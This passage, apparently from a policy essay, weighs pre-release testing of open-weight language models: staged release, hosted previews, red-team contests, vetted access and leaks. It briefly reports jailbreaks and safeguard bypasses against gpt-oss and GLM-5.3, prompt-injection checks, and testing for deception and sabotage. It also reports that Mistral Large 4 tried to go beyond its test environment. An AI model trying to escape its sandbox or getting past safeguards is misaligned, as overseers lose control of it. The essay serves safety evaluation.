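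For prompt injection, 10% uptake seems easy to reach, because deployers want the fix and a few hosting companies can pass it on to many customers. At 50% uptake, the public's discovery would be worth 110 units, as much as a review by 65 such people. For a flaw that only misusers care about, even 1% uptake may be optimistic. At 1%, the public's discovery would be worth 2.2 units even though it was certain to happen, a tenth as much as a review with more than a 90% chance of finding nothing.

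The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions, two of which favour the review. The first is that the reviewers work independently, so each adds a new chance of finding the flaw. The second is that once the developer knows about the flaw, it can prevent all the harm by repairing the model or keeping the weights private. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption while keeping the rest the same.

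| Change | Value of the review | Value of the public's find | Uptake at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 220u | 0.10 |
| The reviewers all use the same methods and count as one | 2.3 | 220u | 0.01 |
| A find before release prevents only half the harm | 11 | 220u | 0.05 |
| Each reviewer has a 5% chance | 92 | 220u | 0.42 |
| The public has only a 50% chance of finding the flaw | 22 | 110u | 0.20 |
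| The fix takes 12 months | 22 | 120u | 0.18 |
| Publicity makes unfixed copies 25% more harmful from month 2 | 22 | 275u − 55 | 0.28 |

The last row is the only one in which publicizing a flaw can do more harm than good. If uptake of the fix is below 20%, attackers who read about the flaw do more extra harm than the fix prevents. Rescorla worried about this outcome, and AI tools that turn fixes into attacks make that concern more pressing.

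Better reviewers change the result more than anything else in the table. Raising each reviewer's chance of finding the flaw from 1% to 5% makes the review four times as valuable, and public discovery then needs an uptake of more than 40% to match it. Longer reviews and deeper access to the model can raise that chance. Adding reviewers who all run the same standard tests would help little.

The assumption of a steady 10 units of harm a month also fits the worst dangers poorly. If a single attack using the model caused all 230 units six weeks after release, a fix in month 2 would prevent none of that harm, even with perfect uptake, while the review would still be worth 22 units.

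The public will examine the weights whether or not reviewers do, so the more useful question for a developer is how much a review adds. If the public is certain to find the flaw later, the harm that remains without a review is 230 − 220u, where u is the share of harmful use that gets the fix. A review removes 9.6% of that harm on average, which is 22 units when none of the harmful use gets the fix, 11 when half does and 3 when 90% does. Reviewers with a week would do the most good by looking for flaws that misusers would prefer to leave unfixed.

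## Letting more people test before the weights are public

A few reviewers with a week or two will miss a lot, and the public usually gets access too late for its findings to affect the weights. Developers can get some of the benefit of public testing earlier through staged release, which means widening access in steps and publishing the weights last, if at all. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November and kept the largest until last because it worried about misuse.

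What testers can find depends mainly on what they can do to the model.

| Access before release | Who can test | Flaws that prompts reveal | Effects of fine-tuning | Flaws visible only inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous preview on a comparison site | Any visitor, without knowing which model it is | Some, by luck | No | No |
| Hosted service | Any customer | Yes | No | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers or approved testers | Yes | Yes, within the provider's rules | Mostly no |
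| Paid open challenge | Anyone who enters | Yes | Only if the organiser offers it | Only if the organiser offers it |
| Vetted access to the weights | People the developer approves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A hosted service first

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. That day, Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available, although nobody outside the company could download it yet. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026).

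In those eleven days, any customer could look for jailbreaks or check whether K3 obeyed instructions hidden in a document. The British and American government institutes published their joint assessment of K3's hacking ability about four days before the weights came out. The developer could therefore still have kept the weights private after an independent result was public, which is unusual for an open-weight model.

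However, Moonshot had already promised a release date. Two days before the release, its Hugging Face page for K3 (Moonshot AI, *Upcoming release*, 2026) showed a countdown to 27 July and a waiting list of 230 people. A company can still cancel a release after announcing it, but the customers it has been trying to attract would see it back out.

The preview may also have been the best chance most people will get to test K3. Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Just holding the weights would take about 20 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, whereas gpt-oss-120b needs one. Far more people can test a model this large through a hosted service than by downloading it, so a developer loses very few testers by offering the service first.

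The French company Mistral did something similar with Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. It opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave 27 October as the release date, but news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral had originally promised the weights by the end of the month, so it met that deadline.

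The people who tried the preview tested a different model from the one Mistral published. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training had raised the published model's scores for coding and cyber defence. If Mistral did this training after the preview opened, it took up nearly all of the 23 days and left outsiders almost no time to test the finished version. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, tools or form of release. Mistral changed both the training and the form of release, so a short second preview of the final version would have been useful.

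Another difficulty is that customers of a hosted service test the model together with the company's filters. The Russian article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports Mistral's warning that the protections on its own service don't automatically come with the weights, so companies that run the model themselves need to build their own. A jailbreak that fails against the hosted version may therefore work on a downloaded copy. Testing a version with fewer restrictions is closer to an attacker's situation, and Mistral planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities do this before the release, according to Cybernews.

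A hosted service also lets the developer see what people ask for, which it can't do after releasing the weights. Mistral says it adjusts its safeguards using what it learns from monitoring its live service. Logs of attempted fraud or hacking could also help a developer decide whether to publish weights at all.

### Letting outsiders fine-tune the model without downloading it

A preview that accepts only prompts can't show what fine-tuning will do. Tse and colleagues explain that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. If the best jailbreak gets a model to answer 40 out of 100 dangerous questions, someone who can modify the weights can get at least 40 answered, and possibly many more. A preview can therefore give strong evidence that the weights are unsafe to publish, but only weak evidence that they are safe.

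Hosted fine-tuning solves part of this problem. Customers send the provider their training data and choose how to train the model, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, recommends this as a stage between ordinary hosted access and publishing the weights. The company accepts that people can do more harm this way than with prompts alone, but the provider keeps its usual controls.

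The provider's rules also limit what testers can learn. A company that checks training data will reject a set of examples designed to remove refusals, which is exactly what a tester needs to try. Approved testers would need an exemption, and the developer would have to supervise them closely. (Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it is recommending a stage that would bring it business.)

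### Anonymous previews

Comparison sites such as LMArena let visitors try a model before its developer has announced it. In April 2024, LMSYS, which then ran the site, published a policy that let developers enter unreleased models under anonymous names (quoted in Willison, 2024). LMSYS counted a model as unreleased only if its weights weren't public and no public service offered it, so developers had to arrange an anonymous preview before any public launch, including a hosted one.

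Testing a model anonymously on a public site requires little of a developer and can reach many people, who judge the answers without being influenced by the company's name. But the site chooses which models visitors get, so they can't easily try the same jailbreak on one model eight times, which is roughly how the Chicago team got past gpt-oss-20b's refusals. They also can't warn others about a model they can't identify.

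Votes are also a poor way to find flaws that people enjoy. The flattering version of GPT-4o might have done well in such a contest. As the Llama 4 episode showed, the version that visitors vote on may also differ from the one the developer publishes.

### A paid challenge before release

OpenAI's red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss opened on the day of the release, too late for the results to affect those weights. The company could have run the three-week contest on a hosted copy during the July delay, although judging the entries would have taken longer.

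Many contestants could have used a hosted copy. The Holistic AI team, for example, used only prompts. It would have been harder for Charles Ye and Jasmine C., who needed to see the model's internal activity. A developer could offer contestants tools for recording that activity on its own servers, though this would take more work than opening an ordinary chat service.

Money isn't the main obstacle for a large company. The $500,000 prize fund was about an eighth of the estimated $4 million computing cost of the larger model's main training run. A small developer may not have that much to spare, but it could offer smaller prizes or share a contest with others.

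Deciding when contestants can publish their findings is harder. If they can publish immediately, attackers learn about each flaw before the developer has fixed it. But if they need the developer's permission, the public again depends on the developer to disclose flaws. A reasonable compromise would be to let contestants publish on a fixed date, whether or not the developer has released the weights by then.

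People who want to misuse a model may also stay out of the contest and keep a good jailbreak secret until the weights are public and nobody can repair them. A large prize makes this less attractive but can't rule it out. People could withhold jailbreaks from any preview for the same reason.

### Access for vetted testers

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's own figures for both models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws in code, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On turning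 flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia later wrote its risk management framework with Z.ai, so Wagner isn't a disinterested observer, but others could easily have disputed his claim.

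Vetted partners can look for flaws in the model, which the developer may then repair, and use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave trusted organisations early access to the closed model Mythos Preview for defensive work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

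The defensive work helps even if the developer is certain to publish the weights, but two weeks is a short head start. Even Windows Autopatch needs a week to reach most of its devices, so Z.ai's partners would have had to find the flaws and write the fixes within about a week for most users to get the fixes in time.

Later tests suggest that much remained to be tested after the two weeks. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in late September that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. A month later, Epoch AI published its Firefox test. A partner with hosted access could have tried this test before the release, although designing it would probably have taken longer than two weeks. Z.ai may have known about both weaknesses and decided to release the weights anyway.

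Partners who only use a hosted model still can't examine its internals. Doing so requires either the weights or white-box access on the developer's servers.

#### When a vetted copy gets out

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Llama 3.1 405B also reportedly circulated online shortly before its official release in July 2024, but that leak, if it happened, matters less because Meta was about to publish the model anyway.

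A leak does the most damage when the review would have led the developer to keep the weights private, because it then has the same effect as a release. If the model was safe enough to publish, the developer loses only some control over the launch.

Each extra person with a copy makes a leak more likely. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten people and 63% with 100. Adding testers is valuable because it also makes it more likely that someone finds a problem. But past a certain number of testers, giving out copies of a possibly dangerous model will probably make it public eventually.

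Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose sandboxes, controlled environments where researchers can experiment with a model without getting the weights. This makes a leak much less likely. Somebody has to build and staff the sandbox, though, and researchers may find it slower or more restrictive than their own machines. Developers can also hide a different mark in each copy of the weights to identify who leaked it. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat such marks with some effort, and in any case a mark helps only after the leak.

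### Widening access as evidence comes in

A developer can combine these kinds of access in stages and use what it learns at each stage to decide whether to continue. Thinking Machines suggests starting by giving defenders early hosted access so that they can find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders then fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers examine its internals. The public gets a monitored service before anyone can download the weights. The order of these stages can vary.

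Thinking Machines published this plan after releasing two open-weight models of its own, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It doesn't say that either went through these stages. Instead, it describes its own tests and those of four outside organisations with early access, each of which covered a different subject:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how Inkling treated vulnerable users.
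- FAR.AI studied hacking and weapons of mass destruction.
- Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage.

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, it doesn't describe any attempt to train the models to be better at the harmful tasks. Its conclusion also rests on marginal risk.

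Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want a model's openness to depend on the evidence that it is safe. Most models could remain freely downloadable. Only verified researchers could download the weights of the most capable models if those models had clear scientific value but exceeded agreed safety thresholds. The group accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, and suggests that developers could do more to help people use existing open models instead of always publishing stronger ones.

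Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model in full if the risk would remain acceptable even after somebody removed its refusals or fine-tuned it for harm. In the yellow zone, they should restrict or stage access, for example by hosting the model while they decide whether to release the weights. They should suspend the release of a red-zone model until they have re-evaluated it.

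They also argue that an open-weight release should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can modify the model and nobody can revoke their access. By this standard, a model could be acceptable as a hosted service but too dangerous to release as a download, which gives a developer a principled reason to stop after the hosted stage even if the preview succeeds.

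None of the three proposals fully settles how much evidence is enough. Thinking Machines lists this among its open questions, along with what should make a developer pause. Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to help set the thresholds. Tse and colleagues refer to a companion document for specific red lines but recommend an overall judgement about where a release falls, including how well society could withstand the harm. A developer eager to publish could therefore call its release staged while deciding for itself that it had passed each stage.

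### Has a preview changed a release?

There is no public evidence that a flaw found in a preview delayed or stopped any of the releases described here. Z.ai announced its two-week delay when it unveiled GLM-5.3, so the partners' findings can't have caused it. Moonshot published K3 on the date it had announced, after the governments' assessment had appeared.

Mistral comes closest to showing that outside testing led to changes. It says it used feedback from the preview, and news.at reports that the company admitted that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards accordingly. But no published account links a particular outside finding to a particular change. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said at the launch that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, and that Mistral had expected this and been able to prevent it. The company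 went ahead with the release.

Developers may make changes without explaining them, especially if the explanation would reveal an attack. They could still publish how many serious flaws testers reported, how many of those they fixed, and whether any of this affected the release date. Outsiders could then tell whether a preview informs the release decision or mainly builds interest in the model.

The willingness to act has a large effect on what a preview is worth. Take the invented flaw from the previous section, which causes 230 units of harm if nobody fixes it, and suppose that 1,000 people try the hosted model, each with a 0.1% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

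1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If the developer always acts on the discovery, the preview prevents about 145 units of harm on average, compared with 22 for the ten reviewers. If the developer acts only 15% of the time, the preview prevents no more harm than those reviewers do. If people can find the flaw only by fine-tuning the model, a preview limited to prompts prevents no harm, however many people take part.

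### The cost of waiting

Developers object that a delay lets competitors get ahead, but the cases so far suggest that they can tolerate short delays. K3's hosted preview, GLM-5.3's delay and Mistral Large 4's preview each lasted between 11 and 23 days, much less than the months by which open models trailed the best closed ones on hacking tasks in July.

A hosted preview may even help the developer commercially. Until the weights are out, other hosting companies can't offer the model, so anyone who wants to use it has to go to the developer or its partners. The developer also gets attention twice, when the preview launches and again when the weights are released.

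Longer delays are harder to justify to investors, and a developer that waits alone may achieve little. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 partly because of concerns about weapons, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks, though they acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the same risks. But if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model one week into a developer's extra month of testing, the delay protects people for only that week. This supports setting common standards as much as publishing sooner.

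Delay also hurts defenders, because people who want to run a model on their own machines to protect a hospital or a bank have to wait along with everyone else. Thinking Machines says the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. Early access reduces this harm, at least for the defenders the developer chooses.

### Who gets in

Z.ai criticised arrangements in which a few closed providers control advanced cyber-defence tools, and said that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have them too. But Z.ai also chose its own first partners and planned to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws. Once Z.ai published the weights,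 it could no longer choose which defenders or attackers could use the model.

Companies have a reason to prefer partners who are also customers. Mistral gave a specialised version of Large 4 to selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Such firms have relevant skills, but a university researcher who has criticised Mistral might be just as useful and less likely to be invited.

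Özcan and colleagues suggest learning from biomedical research. UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health information, give sensitive data to researchers who can prove their identity and agree to protect it. Unlike an AI company, neither has a commercial launch that depends on what the researchers conclude, so a company copying the system would need someone else to handle applications. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a university consortium, could do this, with published criteria and a right of appeal. The developer would still have to agree, but it would no longer pick all the testers.
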